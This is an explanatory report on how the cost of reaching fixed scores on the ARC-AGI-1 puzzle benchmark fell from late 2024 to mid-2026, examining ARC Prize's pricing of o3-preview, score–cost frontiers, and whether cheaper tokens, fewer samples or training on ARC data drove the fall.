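# The falling cost of reaching a fixed score on ARC-AGI-1, 2024–2026

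## What does cost per task on ARC-AGI-1 measure?

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles that tests whether an AI system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published it in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, runs the test on commercial AI models. Since December 2024, the foundation has reported each score with a cost per task, which is roughly what a customer would pay to have the system try one puzzle.

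In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) now lists that run at $26 per task, though the organisation has also priced it at $200. By August 2026, V4 Flash 0731, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 89.0% for about $0.02 per task, according to ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026). We need to know what these dollar figures count before we can say how much cheaper the test has become.

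### The puzzles and the marking

Each task is a puzzle with a few example pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the input grid into the output grid in every pair. The solver must then produce the output for a new input grid. Grids go up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and the median task has three example pairs (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2024*, 2024).

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* gives a toy example on two-by-two grids, with numbers standing for colours. The first input has a single 1, and its output is four 1s. The second has a single 4 in a different corner, and its output is four 4s. The third pair does the same with a 6. The test input has a single 8, so the answer is four 8s. Real tasks are larger and much less obvious, but they work the same way. An answer with even one wrong cell scores zero.

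The solver gets two attempts at each test grid. ARC Prize (2025) explained that some tasks are deliberately ambiguous, and that a second attempt also allows for unintended ambiguities and mistakes. Two people who tried the benchmark's private tasks scored 97% and 98%, but they were not typical. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of human performance, found an average accuracy of 60.2% on the public evaluation tasks after two attempts.

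ARC-AGI-1 has 1,000 tasks. ARC Prize publishes 400 easier ones for training and 400 harder ones for evaluation, and keeps 100 fully private for its competitions. The remaining 100 make up the semi-private set, which it uses to test commercial models. This set is only semi-private because testing a company's model means sending the tasks to that company's servers. ARC Prize requires the companies to agree not to retain the data, but acknowledges that some leakage is possible over time.

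A hidden set matters because the public answers are on GitHub, a source of training data for language models, and because the public tasks seem to be easier. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that icecuber, the program that won the 2020 contest, solved 39% of the public evaluation tasks but only 17% of the semi-private ones. Semi-private scores are therefore the ones to use when tracking cost.

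To verify a commercial model's score, ARC Prize runs the model using open-source test code. The model receives a task and returns a grid, and it cannot search the web or run programs. When an outside team submits its own system, ARC Prize audits the code, reruns it on the semi-private set, and accepts the score if it is within ten percentage points of the public one. Missing answers count as wrong. When the released version of o3 returned only 93 of 100 answers at its medium setting, ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) recorded the other seven as failures.

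ARC Prize scores each system on a single run of 100 tasks, which leaves some noise in the results. If the tasks are a random sample from a larger pool, a system able to solve 85% of the pool has a standard error of about 3.6 points on its score. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable because they all face the same 100 tasks, but a one-point gap is still a difference of only one task.

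### Tokens times price

Companies charge for language models by the token, a piece of text that the model reads or writes, and quote prices per million tokens. The basic formula is short:

cost per task = (tokens used × token price) ÷ number of tasks

Suppose a model gets through 5 million tokens on 100 tasks, at $10 per million. The whole run costs $50, which is $0.50 per task, or 50,000 tokens' worth. (These numbers are invented.)

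In practice, reading and writing usually have different prices, and ARC Prize's *Testing systems with ARC-AGI* (2024), the guide to its test code, has a separate entry for each. A model that reads 10,000 tokens per task at $2 per million and writes 40,000 at $12 per million also costs $0.50 per task, with two cents for reading and 48 for writing.

Most of what a model writes is usually reasoning, the working it produces before it answers, and the amount can vary enormously. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that on one ARC-AGI-1 task, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode built for longer thought, used 138,000. At the invented price of $10 per million tokens, that reasoning would cost about a tenth of a cent for Pro and $1.38 for Deep Think.

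The formula divides by the number of tasks attempted, including those the system fails. A system that costs $0.50 per task and scores 50% therefore costs $1.00 per correct answer. This matters quite a lot when comparing a weak system with a strong one, but little when two systems have similar scores.

Cost per task leaves out several real costs, the biggest of which is training. What a company spends on training a model affects the figure only through the prices the company sets. The provider's own running costs are also left out, because ARC Prize uses published retail rates and ignores margins. If a company halves its prices to win customers, its cost per task halves, even if running the model takes just as much computation as before.

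Cost per task also doesn't measure time. ARC Prize listed minutes per task next to dollars for the o3 preview, but its leaderboard plots score against dollars, so a slow, cheap model looks better than a fast, expensive one with the same score.

### One model, several points

A single model often appears on that leaderboard as several connected points. Many models have a reasoning effort setting, with levels such as low, medium, high and max, that controls how long the model works before answering, and ARC Prize often tests several levels. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports, for example, that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.0% at $0.67 per task on low effort, 91.5% at $0.91 on medium, 92.0% at $1.04 on high and 92.5% at $2.33 on max, so the last half point more than doubled the cost.

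Extra effort sometimes doesn't improve the score. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 97.5% at both high and max effort. When ARC Prize compared medium and high effort in the released o3 on the same tasks, the model consistently used more tokens at high effort to reach the same answers.

So asking what a model costs on ARC-AGI-1 has no single answer, and neither does asking what it scores. A fair comparison has to handle both numbers at once, which is the job of the score–cost frontier: the systems that no other system beats on both score and cost. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, from mid-2025, has enough numbers to build one by hand. These are its systems with scores above 30%:

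| System | Score | Cost per task | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview (low) | 75.7% | $200 | Yes |
| o3 (high) | 60.8% | $0.50 | Yes |
| o3-pro (high) | 59.3% | $4.16 | No: o3 beats it |
| o4-mini (high) | 58.7% | $0.406 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0% | $0.366 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35.7% | $1.25 | No: Sonnet 4 beats it |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.3% | $0.037 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.0% | $0.569 | No: Flash beats it |

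Three of the eight drop out, and each was the premium product in its family. o3-pro, for example, cost about eight times as much as o3 and scored lower.

The fixed-score cost is the cost per task of the cheapest system on this frontier that scores at or above the chosen level. In mid-2025, that system was o4-mini for 50% ($0.406), o3 for 60% ($0.50), and the o3 preview for 75% ($200, ARC Prize's figure at the time). Raising the score from 60% to 75% multiplied the cost by 400, so a claim that "ARC-AGI-1 got cheaper" is not very informative unless it specifies the score.

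Systems that score below the line are excluded, even if they come close, because the last few points tend to be the most expensive, and even a small allowance for near misses can produce a large false saving. With the line at 92.5%, for example, the cost for Opus 4.8 is $2.33. Including systems that fall half a point short lowers it to $1.04, even though nobody has built a new system or cut a price.

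Counting systems that score well above the line also has a drawback, though a milder one. A model that scores 89% counts towards a 75% line, but a buyer satisfied with 75% might have managed with something cheaper that nobody tested. The fixed-score cost is therefore an upper limit on the lowest cost of reaching that score at the time. If the old system barely cleared the line and the new one clears it easily, the measured fall in cost probably understates the fall at equal scores.

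The fixed-score cost is the lowest cost at which any system tested so far has reached that score, so it can never rise. It stays the same even if a company raises its prices or withdraws a cheap model.

To compare falls over different lengths of time, it helps to turn each into an annual factor, the number by which the cost is divided each year:

annual factor = (old cost ÷ new cost)^(1 ÷ years)

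Suppose, in another invented case, that a cost falls from $8.00 to $0.50 over two years. The ratio is 16 and its square root is 4, so the cost fell fourfold per year. If the same drop took six months, the ratio would be squared instead, giving an annual factor of 256. That factor is calculated correctly but would make a poor forecast, because costs on a benchmark fall in jumps when somebody releases a new model, and a short window around one jump gives a very high rate that may not last the year. An annual factor is therefore useful only when quoted with the dates it covers.

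### Why ARC Prize asks for a price

When ARC Prize launched its public leaderboard in 2024, well before o3, it was worried that people could buy high scores. It pointed out that someone with unlimited computing power could solve the puzzles by brute force, trying simple programs until one fitted the examples.

Later that year Chollet and colleagues considered a more sophisticated version by Ryan Greenblatt, an engineer at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who had scored 43% on the semi-private set by having OpenAI's GPT-4o write thousands of candidate programs for each task. They estimated that an approach like his could reach 85% with about 100 million programs per task, on a budget of several million dollars for 100 tasks. Any method that searches can raise its score by searching more. They concluded that a score now has to be attributed to both an approach and its compute budget.

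ARC Prize tested the o3 preview at two levels of computing power, 172-fold apart, and got two quite different scores. In the same announcement, it made efficiency "a required metric" for reporting results. It called cost an "initial proxy" for efficiency and "a solid starting point", and said the industry would still have to work out which measure tracks efficiency best. A few months later, ARC Prize explained that it had started with cost because, of the available measures, it is the easiest to compare between people and machines. By mid-2025 it was blunter, writing, "Naked accuracy scores are marketing, not science."

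The leaderboard also has a spending limit of $10,000 per run, or an average of $100 for each of the 100 semi-private tasks. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, whose notes cover all versions of the test, includes only systems that cost less than the limit to run, so very expensive ways of reaching a score are mostly missing from the record. ARC Prize has published some runs above the limit, however. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports runs that cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 on ARC-AGI-3, a later version made of interactive games.

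In December 2024, ARC Prize wrote that a person would solve ARC-AGI-1 tasks for roughly $5 each, and said it knew this from having paid people to do so. Three months later it listed its human panel at $17 per task, but guessed that the true limit was between $2 and $5. The $17 comes from testing people on ARC-AGI-2, the harder second version. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that those participants received $115 to $150 for attending a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved correctly. The bonus equals ARC Prize's December estimate, and the sessions had begun in November 2024, so that estimate may leave out the attendance fee.

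The $5 figure also doesn't correspond to a known score. At the average accuracy in *H-ARC*, one person with two attempts per task would score well below 75%. The $5 is best read as a rough wage for one attempt at a puzzle. It is good enough to tell whether a model costs far more or far less than a person, but not much use for finer comparisons.

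## How far has the cost of a fixed score fallen since December 2024?

Scoring at least 75% on ARC-AGI-1 cost $26 per task in December 2024 and about $0.02 at the end of July 2026, a 1,300-fold fall in a little over 19 months. However, ARC Prize had to use another model's token price to calculate the $26. For most of 2025 it used a much higher one, which gave $200 per task and would make the fall 10,000-fold.

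### Three prices for the same run

OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so it never set a token price for the system, but ARC Prize knew how many tokens the system had used. The run that scored 75.7% used 33.5 million tokens for 100 tasks, with six samples (separate attempts at the same puzzle) per task. A second run, with 1,024 samples per task, used 5.7 billion tokens and scored 87.5%.

To turn tokens into dollars, ARC Prize has used the prices of three other OpenAI models in turn:

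| In use from | Price borrowed from | Per million tokens | 75.7% run, per task | 87.5% run, per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o1 | about $60 | about $20 | about $3,400 |
| 24 March 2025 | o1-pro | about $600 | about $200 | about $34,000 |
| 10 December 2025 | o3-pro | $80 | $26 | $4,560 |

The first two figures in the last column are the run's tokens multiplied by the borrowed price. The $26 comes from $26.80, which ARC Prize truncates to $26 in its results table and rounds to $27 in its text.

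Of the three prices for the smaller run, $200 looks like an outlier. The first estimate used the price of the reasoning model OpenAI was selling at the time, the latest uses the price of the premium version of o3, and the two are within about a third of each other. The $200 figure also seems inconsistent with ARC Prize's rules. It would put the whole run at $20,000, twice the $10,000 limit for the public leaderboard, yet ARC Prize gave the run first place there because it was under the limit.

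Still, nobody outside OpenAI knows what the company would have charged for the preview. Its price can't be inferred from the released o3's, because OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released model doesn't offer the preview's level of computing power. The $26 figure is the better default, but many published comparisons use $200, so it helps to consider both.

ARC Prize seems to have left one row of its table out of the last repricing. The row covers the smaller configuration of o3-preview on the 400 public tasks, where it scored 82.8% and used 111 million tokens. The listed cost is $66,772, or $167 per task. That is about $600 per million tokens, the old o1-pro rate. At $80 per million, the run would cost $8,880, or about $22 per task. The listed cost makes the public tasks look six times as expensive as the semi-private ones, even though the system used fewer tokens on each of them. Using $167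 as the starting point would overstate the fall in cost by a factor of seven or eight.

### The record at two scores

The table below shows the cost of reaching 75%, just under the score of the smaller o3-preview run, and 87.5%, the score of the larger one. Each row is a system that reached the given score for less than the one before it. The falls in cost start from o3-pro prices, with figures based on o1-pro prices in brackets.

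| Line | Date | System | Score | Cost per task | Fall since December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Dec 2024 | o3-preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | $26 ($200) | – |
| 75% | Sep 2025 | Eric Pang's system | 77.1% | $2.56 | 10× (78×) |
| 75% | Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 75.0% | $0.49 | 53× (406×) |
| 75% | Dec 2025 | Gemini 3 Flash | 84.7% | $0.17 | 150× (1,200×) |
| 75% | Jul 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 89.0% | $0.02 | 1,300× (10,000×) |
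| 87.5% | Dec 2024 | o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 ($34,000) | – |
| 87.5% | Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 87.5% | $44 (estimate) | 100× (770×) |
| 87.5% | Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.65 | 390× (2,900×) |
| 87.5% | Feb 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | about $0.52 | 8,800× (66,000×) |
| 87.5% | Jul 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 89.0% | $0.02 | 228,000× (1.7 million×) |

A cheap model from the spring of 2026 might belong between the last two rows of either series. Adding it would make the final drop in cost smaller but leave the total drop unchanged.

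The cost of scoring 75% did not fall for nine months. The cheaper models that companies began selling in the first half of 2025 all scored well below that.

In September 2025, two independent researchers, Jeremy Berman and Eric Pang, produced the first systems to pass 75% more cheaply. Each uses a search program that has a commercial language model propose many candidate rules for a puzzle, checks them against the example pairs, and uses the results to produce better candidates (ARC Prize, 2025). Berman's system writes its rules in ordinary English, while Pang's writes them in Python and builds a library of useful pieces as it goes. On ARC Prize's leaderboard, Berman's scored 79.6% at $8.42 per task and Pang's scored 77.1% at $2.56, the lowest cost for passing 75% at that time.

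Two months later, an ordinary commercial model reached the score without any such wrapping. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% at $0.493 per task, according to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a forum post comparing that month's new models. It only just qualifies, since its score is slightly below o3-preview's 75.7%. With a threshold of exactly 75.7%, the cheapest qualifying system that November was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 80% at $1.47. The choice of threshold mattered for only a few weeks, until Google released Gemini 3 Flash, which scored well above 75.7% at $0.17.

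DeepSeek's $0.02 is for V4 Flash 0731 at maximum reasoning effort, which is more effort than the model needs to score 75%. In ARC Prize's tests, it scored 87.0% at high effort and 84.0% at low effort. ARC Prize published no separate ARC-AGI-1 costs for those two settings, but models normally write less at low effort, so reaching 75% probably cost less than $0.02 by then.

### Why the higher line fell so much further

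The cost of scoring 87.5% has fallen so far mainly because it started so high. OpenAI chose the two sample sizes for the December 2024 test, six and 1,024, and nobody published a result for a size in between. Going from six samples to 1,024 multiplied the cost by 170 and raised the score by 11.8 points, or about 1.6 points for each doubling of cost.

If the score had climbed at that steady rate, about 350 samples per task would have been enough for 85%, at a cost of around $1,500 (at o3-pro prices). But because there are only two runs to go on, the recorded cost of 85% in December 2024 is the full $4,560. If the gains shrank as samples were added, which is common with this kind of method, OpenAI could have come close to 87.5% for much less. The 228,000-fold figure is calculated correctly from the published results, but it compares a model that DeepSeek sells cheaply to everyone with a run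 that OpenAI made to show how high the score could go.

The second price in that series, $44.26 for Deep Think, is also uncertain. Google had not released the model when ARC Prize tested it, and *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the price as an estimate. This is consistent with the notes to ARC Prize's leaderboard, which mention that costs for a model awaiting release are provisional and based on Gemini 3 Pro's prices. The estimate does not affect the total fall in cost, because GPT-5.2 Pro beat that price within a month.

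The cost gap between scoring 76% and scoring 88% has closed, regardless of how o3-preview is priced. In December 2024, reaching 88% cost 170 times as much as reaching 76%. In July 2026, the same two-cent run met both thresholds.

### How fast is that per year?

ARC Prize published the o3-preview results on 20 December 2024 and dates the DeepSeek result to 31 July 2026. That is 588 days, or 1.61 years. For the 75% line, the annual factors are:

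| Starting price | Total fall | Annual factor | Annual factor if $0.02 is really $0.025 to $0.015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 (o1) | 1,000× | 73 | 64 to 87 |
| $26 (o3-pro) | 1,300× | 86 | 75 to 103 |
| $200 (o1-pro) | 10,000× | 305 | 266 to 365 |

The last column is there because ARC Prize rounds costs to the cent, which makes a large difference when the cost is only two cents. The true cost could be from 1.5 to 2.5 cents, so the 1,300-fold fall could be as small as 1,040-fold or as large as 1,730-fold. The annual factor is less sensitive because the fall took more than a year, but it could still be 13% lower or 20% higher. Using $200 instead of $26 as the starting cost matters far more, since it multiplies the annual factor by three and a half.

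The choice of starting price also determines whether the fall appears to have slowed. Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) divides the period roughly in half. Starting from $26, the cost of scoring 75% fell about 77-fold a year up to that point and about 99-fold a year from then until July 2026, which is roughly steady given the rounding. Starting from $200, the cost fell over 700-fold a year in the first half, so the second half looks like a sharp slowdown.

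In the second stretch, the cost fell from $0.49 to $0.02, about 25-fold in eight and a half months. Both figures use prices that customers could actually pay, and neither involves o3-preview, so this is the safest number in the series for anyone who distrusts every price for that model. But the period is short, and with rounding the annualized fall could be anywhere from 72-fold to 149-fold.

Between the same dates, the cost of scoring 87.5% fell by a factor of about 2,100 per year, using o3-pro prices. Reading this as a general rate of progress would be a mistake, given how OpenAI chose the starting run.

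### The 300-fold and 390-fold claims

Mordi reported on the site Aigazine that OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, scored 72.8% at $0.674 per task on its high setting, compared with 75.7% at $200 for o3-preview. That makes GPT-5.1 about 300 times cheaper per task. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that he had "consistently underestimated" how quickly the price of intelligence falls, and called a 300-fold improvement in one year "nuts".

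The second came in December, when ARC Prize tested GPT-5.2 Pro. The model scored 90.5% at just under $12 per task. ARC Prize compared this with the larger o3-preview run, which cost about $4,500 per task, and calculated a 390-fold improvement in a year. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* repeated the comparison as a sign of "stark" gains in computational efficiency.

Read one after the other, these look like two measurements of the same trend, with the improvement growing from 300-fold to 390-fold in a month. But ARC Prize had repriced o3-preview in between. The first claim uses o1-pro prices and the second uses o3-pro prices. On a common basis they are nowhere near each other:

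| Comparison | At o1-pro prices | At o3-pro prices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 against the 6-sample run | 297× | 39× |
| GPT-5.2 Pro against the 1,024-sample run | about 2,900× | 391× |

The cost reduction that impressed Altman shrinks to about 39-fold at ARC Prize's current price. GPT-5.1 also scored 2.9 points below the score it was supposed to match. That gap is within the noise of the test, but a comparison at a fixed score should still exclude GPT-5.1.

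Within days, Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 75.0% for less money than OpenAI's GPT-5.1, a 406-fold fall from the $200 price. Someone who accepted that price in November 2025 would have been right to claim a fall of "more than 300-fold", but for Gemini 3 Pro rather than GPT-5.1.

The 390-fold claim is sounder. GPT-5.2 Pro beat the older score by three points, and the comparison uses the price ARC Prize still stands by. Its weakness is that the old run used 1,024 samples per task. By the end of July 2026, DeepSeek's model was reaching 89.0% for nearly 600 times less than GPT-5.2 Pro had cost. That drop took under eight months and was larger than the 390-fold drop over the previous twelve.

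### Has anything beaten two cents since?

The cost may well have fallen further since DeepSeek's model, but no published figure confirms this. ARC Prize's *Results*, a dated list of scores, has 27 entries between that model and 20 November 2026. Of these, 24 scored above 75%, and 23 of those reached 87.5%. The list omits costs, so it shows only how common such scores have become.

The obvious candidate for reaching 75% at a lower cost is DeepSeek's successor model, V4.1 Flash, which scored 94.5% in September. But its output tokens are more expensive. DeepSeek charges $0.60 per million off-peak and double that at peak, according to Franzen's (2026) VentureBeat article on the model's launch. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (max)* lists $0.28 for V4 Flash 0731. Input prices are nearly the same off-peak, so the newer model would have to use less than half as many output tokens per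 puzzle to be cheaper. That seems unlikely to me at full effort, but it might be possible at a low setting with a score still above 75%.

Smaller models are another possibility. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B scored 87.5% in August, and Inkling 2 Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines, scored 84.5% in November. Until somebody publishes a lower cost, $0.02 is an upper limit for both lines.

### What ARC Prize expected

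When ARC Prize announced the o3-preview results, it conceded that the system wasn't economical yet, since a person would do the work for about $5 per task. It predicted that cost-performance would "improve quite dramatically over the next few months and years" and told readers to plan for AI to become competitive with human work fairly soon.

This forecast was good but vague. Pang's system went below $5 nine months later with a score slightly above o3-preview's, and by July 2026 the cost was 250 times lower than the human figure. ARC Prize gave no number or date, so we can't tell whether it expected the cost to fall this fast.

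ARC Prize's December 2025 review was more guarded. It again expected costs to fall as engineering improved. But on its first two benchmarks, it thought better engineering could now supply most of the accuracy still needed to win its Grand Prize, while the efficiency gap "remains bottlenecked by science and ideas".

The two-cent result makes the remark look pessimistic about ARC-AGI-1. In the seven and a half months after Gemini 3 Flash appeared, the cost of scoring 75% fell by a further factor of about eight, and the cost of scoring 87.5% fell much more. The result doesn't refute the remark, though, because the prize is for ARC-AGI-2, and DeepSeek's 61.4% on that harder test is well short of the 85% ARC Prize has asked for.

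## Why did the cost fall?

Cost per task falls when a system uses fewer tokens or when tokens get cheaper. Between December 2024 and July 2026, cheaper tokens accounted for most of the fall in the cost of scoring 75%. For a score of 87.5%, the drop in token use mattered at least as much as the drop in token prices, because OpenAI's original run had used 57 million tokens per puzzle.

### Fewer tokens or cheaper tokens?

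ARC Prize published token counts for o3-preview. For later models, we can estimate the count by dividing the cost per task by the price per output token. DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 cost $0.02 per task, which buys about 71,000 tokens at the $0.28 per million that Artificial Analysis lists. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei et al., 2026), a survey of research on the benchmark, reports that GPT-5.2 Pro cost $11.64 per task. That buys about 69,000 tokens at OpenAI's price of $168 per million output tokens (*GPT-5.2 Pro*).

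| From o3-preview with | To | Tokens per task | Change in tokens | Price per million | Change in price | Fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 samples (75.7%) | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (89.0%) | 335,000 → 71,000 | fell 4.7× | $80 → $0.28 | fell 286× | 1,300× |
| 1,024 samples (87.5%) | GPT-5.2 Pro (90.5%) | 57 million → 69,000 | fell 820× | $80 → $168 | rose 2.1× | 390× |
| 1,024 samples (87.5%) | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (89.0%) | 57 million → 71,000 | fell 800× | $80 → $0.28 | fell 286× | 228,000× |

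These estimates assume the whole bill paid for output tokens. Part of it paid for reading the puzzle, so the newer models wrote slightly fewer tokens than the table shows. DeepSeek's cost of two cents is also rounded, so it could have paid for anywhere from 54,000 to 89,000 tokens.

At a score of 75%, the lower price per token alone accounts for most of the fall in cost per puzzle from $26 to $0.02. If o3-preview used its 335,000 tokens per puzzle at DeepSeek's price, each puzzle would cost about nine cents. If DeepSeek's model used its 71,000 tokens at o3-preview's price, each would cost $5.71.

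ARC Prize took the $80 price from o3-pro, and a different choice would change only the price columns and the total. The drop in token price to DeepSeek would be 214-fold if the starting price were o1's $60, and about 2,100-fold if it were o1-pro's $600.

### Was it just less parallel sampling?

Vahdati and colleagues wrote that the 390-fold drop in cost from o3-preview to GPT-5.2 Pro "largely reflects reduced test-time parallelism". They mean parallel sampling, or running a model many times on the same task and choosing among the answers. Their evidence is the difference in sample counts between o3-preview's two runs.

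For that comparison, the token counts support the survey's explanation. Each o3-preview sample used about 56,000 tokens in both runs, so GPT-5.2 Pro's 69,000 tokens per task equal about one and a quarter samples. The price per token doubled, so lower token use accounts for more than the entire saving. The survey also credits "lower API costs", but that is wrong at ARC Prize's current price for o3-preview.

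Using fewer samples can't explain most of the 1,300-fold fall in cost at a score of 75%. OpenAI used only six samples per task in its 75% run, so cutting them to one would reduce the cost by at most a factor of six. DeepSeek's model saved nearly that much, and the remaining factor of 286 came from cheaper tokens.

GPT-5.2 Pro, however, may still run samples in parallel where customers can't see them. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (a safety document published with the model) describes the Pro setting, the successor to o3-pro, as using parallel computation. The developer page, OpenAI's *GPT-5 pro*, mentions only "more compute to think harder". GPT-5.2 Pro costs 12 times as much per output token as the standard model, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.2* lists at $14 per million output tokens.

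If the whole premium pays for hidden samples, the $11.64 covers about 830,000 tokens at the standard price. Token use would then have fallen 69-fold instead of 820-fold, and the token price would have fallen nearly 6-fold instead of doubling. Lower token use would still be the larger cause of the fall in cost, but by a much smaller margin. If o3-pro's price includes a similar premium, ARC Prize's estimate for o3-preview may include parallel sampling twice, once in the token count and again in the price.

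The survey is less convincing when it contrasts reduced parallelism with "fundamentally more efficient reasoning", because both could have contributed to the fall. OpenAI could not have saved the money just by taking fewer samples from o3-preview, because its score dropped to 75.7% with six samples. If each halving of the sample count below six lowered the score by 1.6 points, the average above six, a single sample would have scored about 72%. The true figure is probably lower, since the first few extra samples usually help the most.

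GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek's model both beat o3-preview's best score, each with a visible token budget not much larger than that of one o3-preview sample. DeepSeek's score is roughly 17 points higher than the estimate for a single o3-preview sample. The saving came from dropping the other thousand parallel samples, which seems to have been possible because individual runs became much better.

### Why tokens got cheaper

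Part of the 286-fold fall in token price probably comes from smaller models, which need less computation for each token. OpenAI has not published o3-preview's size, so we can't calculate how much. But small models have improved quickly. DeepSeek's V4 Flash 0731 scored six points higher than the larger V4 Pro on Artificial Analysis' general index, and ten points higher than the Flash model from April, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash正式版跑分亮相* (2026), a Chinese news report.

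Companies can also cut a model's price without changing its abilities. On 30 July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in its newest family, by 80%, to $1.20 per million output tokens. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that the cut came three weeks after launch.

At low effort, Luna had scored 34.2% on ARC-AGI-1 for $0.04 per task. At the new price, the same answers cost $0.008 per task. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) notes that ARC Prize's listed costs did not yet include the cut on 6 August, so the leaderboard can also lag behind the prices customers pay.

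OpenAI attributes the cut to efficiency. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that Sol, the most powerful GPT‑5.6 model, rewrote low-level code and helped reduce the cost of serving the model by 20%. Sol's experiments also made token generation over 15% more efficient. According to OpenAI engineers quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), Sol looked for calculations that the system could do in advance, skip, or run at the same time.

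Those two gains are too small to explain the new price. If they add up fully, they reduce costs by about 30%, but an 80% price cut at a constant margin requires costs to fall by 80%. OpenAI also mentions better routing, a better match between workloads and hardware, and years of earlier improvements, which could account for some of the remaining savings. Newer chips might also contribute. OpenAI gives no figures for any of these.

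The uneven price cuts suggest that competition also mattered. OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80% and the mid-range Terra by 20%, but left Sol's price unchanged. Engineering savings might differ between models, but such a large difference within one family would be surprising. Axios reported that cheaper Chinese models with downloadable weights had put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices. Luna is the model most exposed to that pressure, and even after the cut, its output tokens cost four times as much as DeepSeek's.

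The same cuts show why token price is a poor guide to model size. Terra's output tokens cost about 2.5 times as much as Luna's on 29 July and ten times as much the next day.

DeepSeek could also be selling below cost to win customers. Its retail prices can't settle this, but the subsidy would have to be enormous to change the overall picture. If DeepSeek charged only a fifth of what its tokens cost to produce, the break-even price would be $1.40 per million. Even at that price, the token price would have fallen 57-fold since o3-preview, and the cost of scoring 75% would have fallen about 270-fold. Other companies' prices offer a check, because ARC Prize links to a downloadable copy of the model that they can host, and they have little reason to lose money promoting DeepSeek.

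### Did the models get better at reasoning, or at ARC?

A model could solve these puzzles with fewer tokens because it reasons better in general, or because it has practised on similar puzzles. Practice could also lower the token price, by allowing a small model to solve puzzles that previously required a large one. So we can't separate general progress from the effects of practice by splitting the fall in cost into token price and token use.

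o3-preview had practised too. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the system on 75% of the public training set. This is allowed, since the training tasks exist to teach the basic concepts behind the puzzles, and OpenAI staff said that they made up a tiny fraction of o3's training data. But ARC Prize had no untrained version to test, so it couldn't measure how much the practice helped.

The released o3 scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium in ARC Prize's tests, far below the preview. OpenAI said it had not trained the released model on ARC data, but that model was also smaller, according to The Decoder, and used less computing power per puzzle. Any of these three differences could explain the lower scores, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on ARC data.

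The best evidence that later models were trained on ARC data comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize gives models each grid as rows of numbers, and its prompt doesn't mention ARC or colours. Yet Chollet and colleagues found 3 labelled "green" and 6 labelled "magenta" in the model's reasoning, which are the correct colours in ARC's own display. They concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model's training.

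They worry that the public and private tasks are so similar that a reasoning model can learn the style of puzzle from the public set and do unusually well on the private one. They believe this is happening on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but can't tell whether companies are doing it on purpose or how many points it adds. They don't think Gemini had memorised the hidden answers.

The developer mvakde argues in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that language models are learning to solve ARC tasks, not to reason in general. His main evidence is that scores collapsed when ARC Prize introduced ARC-AGI-2. If the models had learned general reasoning, he argues, those that did well on the old test should have done well on the new one.

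This is suggestive, but ARC-AGI-2 is also a harder test. Vahdati and colleagues put its average puzzle at 2.7 steps, compared with 1.3 in ARC-AGI-1, and a model with real but limited reasoning ability could easily fail at puzzles that need more steps. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 have also risen since then. The released o3 scored no more than 3% at low or medium effort, while DeepSeek's model scores 61.4% for $0.04 per task. That increase is good evidence against narrow memorisation of ARC-AGI-1, but weaker evidence of general reasoning, because both tests use the same format and companies can train on puzzles that resemble either one.

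We can't assume that the cost of general reasoning also fell 1,300-fold, because an unknown part of the gain may not carry over to other work. This is true even though both the older and newer models trained on ARC tasks, since the newer ones may have trained on them much more. The Luna price cut, by contrast, made every task cheaper for Luna's customers, whatever the model had trained on.

### Small systems built for the puzzles

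Specialised training can make lower scores on ARC-AGI-1 extremely cheap to reach. Pathway's BDH-CQ has only 150 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Engdahl and colleagues trained it on the ARC-AGI-1 training set and several collections of similar puzzles. It reads the example pairs into a memory, repeatedly updates an internal state, and then produces the answer grid without writing out any reasoning.

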